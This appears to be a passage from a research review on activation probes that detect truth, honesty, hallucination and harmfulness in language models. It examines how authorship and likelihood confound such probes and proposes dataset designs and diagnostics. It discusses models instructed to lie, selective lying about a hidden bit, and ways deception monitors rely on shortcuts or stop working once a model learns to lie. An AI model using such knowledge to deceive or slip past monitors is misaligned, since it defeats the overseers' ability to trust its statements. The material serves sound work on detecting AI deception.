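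In a more controlled test, the researchers replaced one assistant turn in conversations from public datasets and asked 14 models to detect the replacement. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But the tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so the test measures whether a model notices a turn that doesn't belong in the conversation.

A probe trained on misaligned transcripts written by something other than the model, and on ordinary transcripts written by the model itself, has the same limitation. Harm and outside authorship always occur together in its training data, so adding more transcripts of the same two kinds would not help separate them.

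### Edited and sampled hallucinations

Hallucinations are easier to study because a model's ordinary output contains both supported and unsupported claims. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's own hallucinations with errors that researchers created. Llama-2-13B summarised news, continued conversations using a given fact, and described restaurants from lists of attributes. Annotators marked everything in its replies that the source material didn't support.

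The datasets with created errors used human-written text instead. For news, editors inserted mistakes into reference summaries. For the other two tasks, the researchers mostly changed the source material so that an unedited human reply no longer matched it. People therefore wrote both the supported and unsupported replies in these datasets, while Llama wrote both kinds in the sampled ones.

The table gives F1 scores. The last two columns are baselines on sampled text, first the average log-probability of the reply and then random guessing at the rate that gives the best F1.

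| Task | Sampled to sampled | Edited to sampled | Sampled to edited | Edited to edited | Log-probability | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Conversations | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Probes trained on edited errors did very well on other edited errors, but on Llama's own errors they were hardly better than log-probability, and on restaurant descriptions they did no better than guessing. Authorship doesn't seem to be the main reason, because probes trained on Llama's text worked well on human conversations and restaurant descriptions despite the change of author.

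A difference in the kind of error is a more likely explanation. Replacing an attribute at random can create an obvious mismatch to which the model assigns very low probability. Llama assigns higher probability to its own errors, because CH-Wang and colleagues sampled only from the two most probable tokens at each step. A probe that learned from the edited errors to detect improbable words would miss many of the sampled ones.

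News summaries are the exception, because transfer from sampled to edited text was also poor there. The probe's F1 was 0.17, so it caught only about one edited summary in ten if at least half its flags were correct. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that different annotation rules may have contributed, and the two datasets also differ in author and type of error.

### Hallucination probes across models

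In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had five models write long factual answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web to check the names, dates and citations in each answer. Supported and invented details often occur in the same answer, so the author and the prompt are the same for both classes. The labels are imperfect, because in a test with deliberately inserted errors, the checking procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

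Obeso and colleagues also report the perplexity baseline that the harmfulness studies lack. The table compares its AUROC with that of a linear probe.

| Test data | Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B, probe | Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity | Llama-3.3-70B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
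| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

On long answers, the probes detected much that perplexity did not. On short trivia answers, perplexity came close to the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model, and output entropy scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.94. A probe trained only on trivia could therefore rely heavily on the model's uncertainty. This reliance might help explain why such probes scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, although the formats differ in other ways too.

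The researchers then tested whether a probe works only with text written by the model it is attached to. They trained a probe for each of the five models on that model's own answers and tested it on the other models' answers. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. For Mistral-Small-24B, training the probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers instead of its own changed the AUROC by no more than 0.02. These probes included small trainable additions to the language model's weights, so purely linear probes may transfer differently.

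A probe can therefore learn from another model's text if that model wrote both classes and made its errors naturally. By analogy, training a harmfulness probe on harmful and harmless replies from one outside model should be safer than training it on the probed model's refusals and someone else's harmful answers. The analogy is imperfect because a hallucinated date can appear in the middle of an otherwise accurate reply, while a typical harmful reply differs from a refusal starting at the first word.

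## How is likelihood matched, and what does matching leave?

To match likelihood, a researcher scores every text with the probed model and keeps only those that can be paired with a text of about the same likelihood from the other class. If a probe still works on the matched texts, it must use something other than likelihood, but that could be authorship. If the probe does worse, it may have relied on likelihood as a shortcut, or matching may have removed some of the information the probe was supposed to detect.

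### Scoring and pairing the texts

The procedure has six steps:

1. Score every text with the probed model in the exact context used for probing, including the system prompt, the question and the chat format. Count only the tokens of the text itself.
2. Choose total or per-token log-likelihood.
3. Pair each text with an unused text from the other class whose log-likelihood differs by no more than a set tolerance, and drop texts without a partner.
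4. Check how far the two classes overlapped, how many texts remain and how they differ from the dropped ones.
5. Confirm that a classifier using likelihood alone is at chance on the matched texts.
6. Retrain the probe on matched texts and test it on other matched texts.

Total log-likelihood suits texts of equal length, or short alternative answers to one question, because it gives the probability that the model would produce the whole answer. However, it can make texts of different lengths look matched when they aren't. Per-token log-likelihood avoids this problem, so it suits texts of different lengths, such as free-form replies. It doesn't remove the difference in length, which needs a separate check.

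Matching likelihood over the whole text is worthwhile even for a probe that uses only the last token. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used linear regression to predict a sentence's per-token log-likelihood from the activation at its last token. The regression explained 51 to 68% of the variation in six base models. A last-token probe can therefore detect how probable the whole sentence was, as well as how surprising its final token is.

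### A worked example

Suppose the model wrote five honest replies and people wrote five dishonest ones. The table gives their log-likelihoods per token.

| Texts | Log-likelihoods | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, by the model | −1.1, −1.4, −1.8, −2.3, −2.9 | −1.90 |
| Dishonest, by people | −1.9, −2.4, −3.0, −3.6, −4.1 | −3.00 |
| Honest, after matching | −1.8, −2.3, −2.9 | −2.33 |
| Dishonest, after matching | −1.9, −2.4, −3.0 | −2.43 |

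A tolerance of 0.15 keeps three pairs and reduces the average gap from 1.1 nats to 0.1. But likelihood alone still separates the matched classes with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.88 before matching, because the model's text is more probable in every pair. The small sample exaggerates the problem, since normally distributed log-likelihoods with the same gap and spread would give an AUROC of about 0.55. The remaining gap tends to favour the model's text because, within any narrow range, its texts cluster towards the more probable end. A larger dataset would allow a smaller tolerance, or a set of pairs in which the human text is more probable half the time.

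Matching doesn't fix the main flaw in this dataset. The model still wrote every honest reply and people wrote every dishonest one, so authorship predicts the label perfectly. Activations can reveal the author even where perplexity identifies the author no better than chance, as the BBC summaries showed.

### Retraining and retesting

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, used a similar procedure to rule out model confidence as an explanation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in two stages on facts about people with made-up names, then trained probes to tell in which stage the model had learned about each person. To control for confidence, they computed seven statistics of the model's output, including its entropy, and divided each into bins. They kept equal numbers of examples from both stages in every combination of bins.

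Comparing a probe trained on the balanced data with one trained on a random subset of the same size separates the effect of balancing from the effect of having less data. Balancing hurt accuracy more than random removal did at only two of the last ten token positions. Balancing on many statistics at once can discard much of the data. In a parallel analysis of six activation statistics, 15 bins per statistic give about 11 million combinations for at most 12,800 training examples.

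To test whether an existing probe relies on likelihood, a researcher can instead match only the test set. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, recommend this for classifiers of brain scans, which can detect age or head motion instead of disease. They select a test set in which the confound doesn't predict the label and train on the rest. If the confound and label are too closely related, the selection produces almost the same test set every time, so they advise checking how much test sets from different random starts overlap. They also describe a simpler check, which compares the classifier's accuracy with that of a prediction from the confound alone.

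### How matched texts differ from ordinary ones

In the example, the honest replies that remain are 0.43 nats per token less probable than the model's average reply, and the dishonest ones are 0.57 nats more probable than the average human reply. The model's improbable replies may concern obscure topics or contain mistakes, and the predictable human replies may be full of stock phrases, so a result on these texts may not hold for ordinary ones.

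Selecting examples to remove a confound can also inflate a classifier's accuracy. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans. Men have larger brains on average, so they selected a subset in which brain size no longer correlated with gender. They expected accuracy to fall, but it didn't. Using simulations, they traced this to the selection, which tended to remove people who were hard to classify. A similar bias could make a probe seem less dependent on likelihood than it is, but it is unclear how large the bias would be with thousands of texts.

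Two texts with the same average surprisal can differ greatly in the surprisal of individual tokens. If every token in a ten-token text has a surprisal of 1 nat, the perplexity is 2.72. A text with nine tokens at 0.1 nats and one at 9.1 has the same perplexity, but a probe that uses the largest value across tokens could easily tell them apart. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) therefore records perplexity after each token as well as for the whole sequence. Researchers can also match the highest surprisal and that of the final token, but each extra requirement leaves fewer matched pairs.

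Texts matched on likelihood under one model may not be matched under another. Even for the same model, the texts need new scores after further training or a change of prompt.

### Alternatives to matching

The table lists what matching and its main alternatives assume.

| Method | What it does | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Keeps pairs of equally probable texts | The classes overlap, and the remaining texts are representative |
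| Generating at a chosen perplexity | Creates false statements about as probable as the true ones | The model knows a fact if it assigns the true statement a low perplexity |
| Regression on activations | Subtracts the part of each activation that likelihood predicts | The activations depend linearly on likelihood, and the probe is linear |
| Regression on scores | Tests whether the probe's score predicts the label better than likelihood alone | The regression correctly describes how likelihood relates to the label |
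| Binning | Compares the classes within narrow ranges of likelihood | Likelihood barely varies within a bin, and both classes occur there |

### False statements at a chosen perplexity

Servedio and colleagues generated new false statements when they replicated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment. For a true statement about hydrogen's atomic number, for example, they substituted each of the other atomic numbers in the data and had the probed model compute the perplexity of each version. They kept the fact only if the true version was among the most probable tenth, assuming that the model otherwise didn't know it. They then sampled a false version from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one, a margin of about 0.1 nats per token.

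The selection depends on each model's own perplexities, so Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B ended up with different datasets. For instance, 336 statements about inventions remained for Llama and 202 for OPT.

The table gives the accuracy of truth classifiers on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. The researchers trained each classifier on topics other than the one they tested it on.

| Topic | Original training and test data | Original training data, new test data | New training and test data |
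|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Inventions | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chemical elements | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Animals | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Companies | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The classifiers trained on the original data scored nine percentage points lower on average when tested on the new data. Most of the drop came from statements about animals, where the original false statements included absurdities like a flying zebra. For OPT, the average at its best layer fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

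The new data doesn't match likelihood exactly. The margin limits how improbable a false statement can be but not how probable, and Servedio and colleagues report that false statements often had lower perplexity than true ones. A classifier that learned to treat probable statements as true should therefore do worse than chance wherever this happens. The 0.74 is good evidence that Llama's classifiers used more than likelihood, particularly on cities. The 0.77 is harder to interpret, because a classifier trained on the new data could have learned the reverse rule, that more probable statements are false.

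The method can introduce other cues. Servedio and colleagues found that models gave certain endings low perplexity regardless of the subject, so these endings may be overrepresented among the false statements. They also acknowledge that perplexity may be a poor guide to what a model knows, since models often assign similar perplexity to text they saw in training and text they didn't.

### Regressing likelihood out

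Regression keeps all the texts and adjusts the activations instead. For each entry $x$ of the activation vector, the researcher estimates how much it changes with log-likelihood and subtracts that part:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat{\beta}\,(\ell - \bar{\ell})$$

Here $\ell$ is the text's log-likelihood, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average over the training texts, and $\hat{\beta}$ is the estimated slope. If an entry rises by 0.5 for each additional nat, the correction subtracts 1.0 from that entry for a text 2 nats above average.

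The researcher should estimate the slope from the training texts only. When Snoek and colleagues estimated it from all their data, including the test examples, accuracy fell below chance in some cases. This bias disappeared when they estimated the slope separately for each training set. Chyzhyk and colleagues add that a straight line can miss a more complex dependence, while a very flexible curve can remove some of the signal of interest.

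Regression can even add the confound to the data when the classifier is non-linear. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested this by treating the label as the confound, so removing it should have made prediction harder. Instead, a decision tree that predicted whether bank customers would open a term deposit improved from an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled the features so that they contained no information about the label, the AUROC still rose, from 0.48 to 0.99. The regression had left tiny numerical differences that revealed the label.

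Logistic regression, the usual method for linear probes, got worse as expected. Small neural networks like Azaria and Mitchell's classifier improved on 7 of 10 datasets, so the shuffling test is a useful check for non-linear probes. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* attributes a similar but smaller improvement to leakage, and identifies a strong confound and many features as risk factors. Activations have thousands of entries, so probing data may have both.

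A researcher can control for likelihood by adjusting the probe's score instead of its inputs. The researcher first predicts the label from likelihood alone, then adds the probe's score as a predictor and measures how much the prediction improves. Adding likelihood to the probe's inputs is not a substitute because, as Snoek and colleagues point out, it gives the classifier more information without showing which part it uses. When Wang and colleagues added likelihood to a probe for grammatical sentences, the probe did not consistently improve, probably because the activations already contained the relevant information. The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with likelihood (0.09 to 0.47 across models and datasets), which is better evidence that it detected more than likelihood.

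As with Kumar's removal of entropy, any such adjustment removes only the quantity the researcher measured.

### Comparing texts within bins

Binning groups texts by likelihood and compares only those in the same bin. Wataoka and colleagues used it to separate the effect of authorship on models' preferences from the effect of perplexity. For a probe, the researcher computes the AUROC in each bin and averages the results, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

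The bins must be narrow. In the ten-text example, bins 1 nat wide reduce the AUROC of likelihood alone only from 0.88 to 0.86. The bin from −1 to −2 contains three texts by the model and one by a person, and the human text is the least probable of the four, so likelihood still separates them. The two human texts below −3 have no model text to match and are excluded.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes a small language model for categories of word meaning, adds a test that shuffles the labels within bins of token frequency, length and other properties. If the bins were based on likelihood instead, shuffling would preserve the relation between likelihood and label across bins but destroy any other link between text and label. A probe retrained on the shuffled labels would show how well likelihood alone can predict the labels. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21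 (about 0.048), so a stricter significance threshold requires more shuffles.

### When truth itself makes a statement more probable

A model may assign high probability to a true statement because it has learned the fact. Likelihood then partly reflects the knowledge a truth probe should detect, so controlling for likelihood can remove real signal. Matching tends to leave true statements to which the model assigns relatively low probability and false statements to which it assigns relatively high probability.

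Suppose a model's activations encode how credible it finds each statement as a number $b$, which averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The log-likelihood, on a suitable scale, is $\ell = b + f$, where $f$ stands for everything else that makes a sentence probable, such as common words, and has standard deviation $\sigma$. If both are normally distributed, a probe that reads $b$ perfectly has an AUROC of 0.92 on all statements. Among equally probable statements, its AUROC is

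$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

| Variation in likelihood from other causes ($\sigma$) | AUROC on all statements | AUROC among equally probable statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

This probe doesn't use a shortcut, but its score still drops from 0.92 to 0.84. If $\sigma$ is zero, likelihood and credibility are the same quantity, and no selection of statements can separate them. So a probe that stays above chance on well-matched statements must detect more than likelihood, but a drop doesn't show that it relied on a shortcut. The same effect could explain part of the decline in Servedio and colleagues' experiment, where the model had to reject more plausible alternatives.

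Regression can remove real signal even from a feature that encodes truth perfectly and doesn't depend on likelihood. If truth and likelihood correlate at 0.85, as in Marks and Tegmark's city statements, likelihood predicts much of the feature, so regression subtracts 72% of the difference between the feature's averages for true and false statements. Under the normality assumption used earlier for likelihood probes, the feature's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.81. Matching would leave the feature intact, provided enough true and false statements overlap in likelihood.

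The objection is weaker when the likelihood gap comes from authorship. If people wrote the lies and the model wrote the honest replies, much of the gap is unrelated to honesty, and removing that part loses nothing of interest. But a reply's log-likelihood is a single number that doesn't separate the author's effect on the gap from the content's.

Whether to control for likelihood depends on the probe's purpose. Snoek and colleagues distinguish predicting a label from explaining what a prediction relies on, and for prediction alone, a correlated cue can be useful. A monitor for false statements could reasonably use likelihood as long as false statements remain improbable. But if further training teaches the model to lie, its lies become probable, and the cue stops working or reverses.

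## Which datasets separate the author from the label?

The author can still predict the label after texts are matched on likelihood, so researchers have to deal with authorship when they build the dataset. They can take both classes from one author, use the same text for both, pair texts that differ in a single fact, or have one model rewrite every text. Each design leaves other cues that a probe can use. To measure how much a probe depends on authorship, researchers need several authors who each write texts in both classes.

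| Design | Clues it removes | Clues it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The probed model samples both classes in one context | Author and prompt | Likelihood, and any style that goes with the label |
| The same text appears in different contexts | Author and wording | The context, and how probable the text is in it |
| Two texts differ in one fact | Author, prompt and most of the wording | The changed word and its surprisal |
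| A third model rewrites both classes | Much of the style | Content, likelihood and traces of the first author |
| Every author writes both classes equally often | Author as a predictor of the label | Likelihood, and different kinds of falsehood by different authors |

### Why accuracy can't show what a probe detects

Suppose the probed model wrote every honest reply in a dataset and people wrote every dishonest one. A probe trained to predict honesty and a probe trained to predict authorship would get the same activations and labels, so they would end up with the same weights. An accuracy of 99% on held-out replies would support both interpretations equally. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two possible targets "perfect aliasing". In the secret-bit game described earlier, it occurs in conversations with allies, where the true bit is always the expected answer.

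A probe for authorship can be distinguished from a probe for the label only on statements where the two differ. The dataset in the opening example, where authorship matches the label 90% of the time, contains 200 such statements: 100 true ones by people and 100 false ones by the model. A probe that detects only authorship has an AUROC of 0.90 on the whole dataset but 0 on these 200 statements, which can be scored separately without collecting new data.

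Choosing a probe by its held-out score can select one that relies on a shortcut. Von Klinski and colleagues normally used the earliest layer with the best validation score. For one probe trained on opposite instructions, that was layer 4, where the probe scored only 0.645 on the persona data and between 0.47 and 0.55 on the four tests that set truth against other cues. They used layer 22 for their main results instead.

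Jayabahu's remedy, described earlier, is to train the probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, so that no weighted sum of the expected answer and the listener's role can reproduce the labels.

Jayabahu states several limits. The remedy needs labelled lies, which a monitor's developers may not have if they have never caught the model lying. The study also made no comparison using equal numbers of training examples. Mixed data rules out the expected answer as the probe's target, but the probe may still detect something other than truth. Moving one trained model's activations along the new direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so the model may not use the information the probe detects.

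When Gemma-2-9B had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a newly trained probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying from the prompt. But a probe trained on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 on the inferred bit, and three attempts to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed.

### One author for both classes

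Sampling honest and dishonest replies from the probed model after the same prompt removes both the author and the prompt as clues. It doesn't make the replies equally probable. If $P(c)$ is the probability that a reply belongs to class $c$, the probability of a particular reply $x$ in that class is $P(c)\,q(x \mid c)$. The average surprisal of the class is therefore $-\ln P(c) + H_c$, where $H_c$ is the entropy of the replies within it, and the gap between the classes is

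$$\text{dishonest} - \text{honest} = \ln\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})} + H_{\text{dishonest}} - H_{\text{honest}}$$

If the model is honest 99 times in 100, the first term is 4.6 nats. If it also has 20 equally likely ways to lie and 10 equally likely ways to be honest, the gap grows to 5.3 nats. Averaged over a 50-token reply, the gap is only about 0.1 nats per token, but most of it may fall on the word where the reply becomes false.

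Rare behaviour is therefore improbable even when the model produces it without instruction. Using prompts on which the model is honest about half the time removes the first term but not the entropy terms. Servedio and colleagues took this approach with correct and incorrect trivia answers. In Obeso and colleagues' hallucination data, supported and invented details came from the same answers, but perplexity alone still distinguished them better than chance.

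### The same text in different contexts

Zou and colleagues' data puts the same statement after both an honest instruction and a deceptive one, which moves the confound from the text to the prompt. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes such pairs as the standard training data for deception probes.

When the model writes its own replies under the two instructions, the overlap between "was told to lie" and "lied" is easy to calculate. Let $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ be the shares of replies that are lies under each instruction. If both instructions are equally common, the two labels agree on a share of

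$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

In Jayabahu's game, Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so $\gamma$ was 1 and no reply could separate the labels. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one. Its $\gamma$ was 0.785, so about a fifth of its replies disobeyed the instruction and can be used for a test. According to Jayabahu, both rates would be meaningful for only one comparable published design, and they weren't reported for it.

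When the inserted text is identical under both instructions, the instruction carries no information about whether the text is false. If a share $f$ of the statements is false, the same share is false under each instruction, so $\gamma$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(1-f)+f] = 0.5$ whatever $f$ is. To show that a probe can still identify the instruction, Jayabahu inserted replies that named no value for the bit and so couldn't misstate it. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 when the test used new conversations and new wordings of the instruction.

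A dataset can also vary the context without instructing the model to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* measures activations on a denial written for the model, after questions it can answer and questions nobody can, so the questions themselves might reveal the class. Schouten and colleagues change a premise instead. "The children are wet" follows from the premise that a picture shows them playing in water, but not from a premise that contradicts the statement. Their controls use irrelevant premises to measure how much a probe's output changes for reasons other than truth.

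Context can change a model's truth direction, the difference between its activations for true and false statements. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared this direction for the same statements with and without background material, in four models. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but never coincided. Adding context also generally increased the distance between the activations for true and false statements. If only one author's texts come with context, a probe may therefore seem to depend on the author when it depends on the context.

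### Pairs that differ in one fact

A minimal pair, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa", keeps the writer, the prompt and most of the words the same. In an ordinary transformer, the activations are identical up to the first changed word. A probe that separates the two sentences before that word must be using information leaked from elsewhere.

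Individual words can still predict the label if some occur mostly in true statements. Pairing both Paris and Tokyo with both France and Japan gives two true and two false statements, with each name occurring once in each class. A classifier that only counts words can't separate the true statements from the false ones, though likelihood still can because the model assigns the true combinations higher probability.

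In longer texts, averaging hides this difference, so the perplexities of the two versions look nearly matched. If the false word's surprisal is 7 nats higher than the true word's, and the other tokens are equally probable in both versions, the average over 50 tokens differs by only 0.14 nats.

When the false version is made by editing the model's own reply, the word that makes it false is one the model didn't write. One solution is to edit the true version too, for example by replacing one correct fact with another. Both versions then contain an inserted word, although the correct word may still be more probable under the model.

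### Rewriting by a third model

If the honest and dishonest replies come from different writers, a third model can paraphrase all of them. This should remove many differences in formatting and vocabulary, but not everything the original writers contributed.

Ardoin and colleagues tested whether a text's author can still be identified after paraphrasing. They used two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each writing with a different vector added to its activations. A classifier was 99.1% accurate at identifying which copy had written a text, and still 89.3% accurate after DIPPER-XXL, a paraphrasing model, had rewritten the texts with one of its strongest settings. The vectors gave each copy an artificial signature, so ordinary signs of authorship may survive paraphrasing better or worse.

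Paraphrasing only one class would add a new authorship difference. When Ardoin and colleagues tested their classifier on human text and text from a model that carried such a signature, it did worse if DIPPER had paraphrased both than if DIPPER had paraphrased only the model's text. They suggest that paraphrasing makes human text look more like the model's to the classifier.

Asking all the models to write in the same style doesn't remove the authorship signal either. Asvin G. and Lindsey told five models to answer as a pirate, and then as a scientist. In both cases, each model's output entropy was still lowest on its own answers.

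Rewriting can also make a label wrong, since a model may correct a false claim or tone down a harmful one, so researchers have to check the labels again. The rewritten texts may differ from those the probe will be used on.

### Crossing author and label

A fully crossed dataset has eight cells, with true and false texts by the probed model, a closely related model, an unrelated model and people. Every cell contains the same number of texts, so knowing who wrote a text doesn't help predict its label. The models and people all answer the same questions, and the researcher collects activations with every text in the same context.

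Separating the author from the label is easier for truth than for honesty, because every author makes factual mistakes. If the probed model lies only when instructed to, removing the instruction makes its lies off-policy, but keeping it only for the lies means the instruction reveals the label. Different authors may also produce different kinds of falsehood. People may repeat popular misconceptions while models invent dates, so researchers should record the type of error.

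The rarest cell determines how many replies a study must collect. The table gives the margin of error for comparing two cells when the true AUROC is 0.5, and the number of replies needed to find enough lies if the model lies once in a hundred replies.

| Texts per cell | 95% margin of error for the AUROC | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.16 | 2,500 |
| 50 | ±0.11 | 5,000 |
| 100 | ±0.08 | 10,000 |
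| 250 | ±0.05 | 25,000 |

Jayabahu uses 25 as the minimum for a feasible comparison, and warns that reaching it doesn't guarantee a precise result. The counts apply to the test set, so training needs additional texts. All versions of a question should go into the same split, or the probe may succeed by recognising questions from training.

The researcher can then train the probe on text by people and the unrelated model, and test it on the probed model's text. This shows whether the probe will work on the text a monitor has to judge. Leaving out each author in turn gives four such tests.

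A different training set shows whether an existing, unbalanced dataset is likely to mislead a probe. The researcher trains only on true texts by the probed model and false texts by people, then tests on all the cells. Suppose a probe's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and that truth and authorship each raise the score by 2 if the probe detects them. The AUROCs are then:

| What the probe detects | True against false, same author | Model against human, same label | True by the model against false by people | True by people against false by the model |
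|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Author | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the comparison that resembles the training data, a probe that detects only authorship has an AUROC of 0.92, the same as a truth probe, so this comparison can't distinguish the two. A probe that detects both authorship and the label looks useless when the two conflict, although it separates true from false well within each author's text. It would still be a poor monitor for mixed text because, with one threshold for all authors, it would misclassify half of the human truths and half of the model's falsehoods. Its overall accuracy would be 74%, compared with 84% for the probe that detects only the label.

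If a probe detects neither, the activations may lack the information, or the probe may have learned something specific to its training texts. Training a new probe on all eight cells helps distinguish these explanations. Researchers should also report the AUROC for each author separately, because a probe may detect truth in the model's text but not in human text.

Comparing four kinds of author helps explain an author effect. If human text scores differently but all three kinds of machine text score alike, the probe probably detects machine style. Ardoin and colleagues' Llama classifiers, which recognised Ministral's summaries as readily as Llama's, fit this explanation. If the probed model and its close relative both differ from the human and the third model, the probe may detect something their family shares. If the scores follow the average log-likelihood of each author's text, likelihood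 alone may explain the effect.

Repeating the experiment but probing the unrelated model instead can separate style from self-familiarity. An effect of style should appear on the same texts as before, while an effect of self-familiarity should move to the texts the unrelated model wrote. Asvin G. and Lindsey used this design to measure entropy, but without truth labels.

No published study appears to cross all four kinds of author with a truth or honesty label. Obeso and colleagues came closest. They trained hallucination probes on five models and tested them on one another's answers, but they didn't include human text. Also, an AUROC computed within one author's answers doesn't measure whether the probe gives that author higher scores overall.

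Even in a perfectly crossed dataset, true statements can be more probable than false ones for every author, so the researcher still has to match or adjust for likelihood within each author's texts.

### Cheap diagnostics

Four checks need no new dataset design, and each can reveal a shortcut that ordinary accuracy misses.

The simplest check is to report how well perplexity alone predicts the label, as recommended earlier for truth probes. An AUROC of 0.2 is as much of a warning as 0.8. Ardoin and colleagues report this baseline for authorship and Obeso and colleagues for hallucination, while CH-Wang and colleagues report average log-probability. Chrabąszcz and colleagues, who studied harmful replies, do not report a perplexity baseline. Von Klinski and colleagues report how often the honest answer was more probable under the original prompts. They do not report this for the test that puts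 both answers under the persona's prompt, where they expect the honest answer to be less probable.

A classifier trained only on the words shows how well surface features predict the label. Wang, Wei and colleagues used one to show that simple phrases were nearly enough to identify malicious requests in their data. Azaria and Mitchell's comparison with BERT served a similar purpose, though BERT may itself encode some of the facts. Ardoin and colleagues report no such classifier.

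A researcher can also train a second probe to predict the author and compare it with the truth or honesty probe. Comparing only the probes' directions can mislead. Jayabahu trained one probe on conversations with allies and another on conversations with both allies and rivals. In four of the reward-trained models, the two probes' final-layer directions had cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.59, yet in most of the reward-trained models the probes ranked conversations with rivals in opposite orders. Two directions at right angles can also give nearly the same scores if the features they detect usually occur together. Correlating the two probes' scores among texts with the same label is a better comparison. Several studies train authorship classifiers, but none of those discussed here appears to compare one with a truth or honesty probe.

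The last check applies the probe to neutral text on matched topics by each author, such as recipes or descriptions of the weather. A deception probe should give similar scores whoever wrote the text. If the threshold is set so that 1% of the model's neutral texts trigger a false alarm, and neutral human texts score one standard deviation higher, about 9% of the human texts will trigger one. Jayabahu applies the same idea to instructions, using replies without a value. No truth or honesty study discussed here appears to report scores on neutral text separately for each author.
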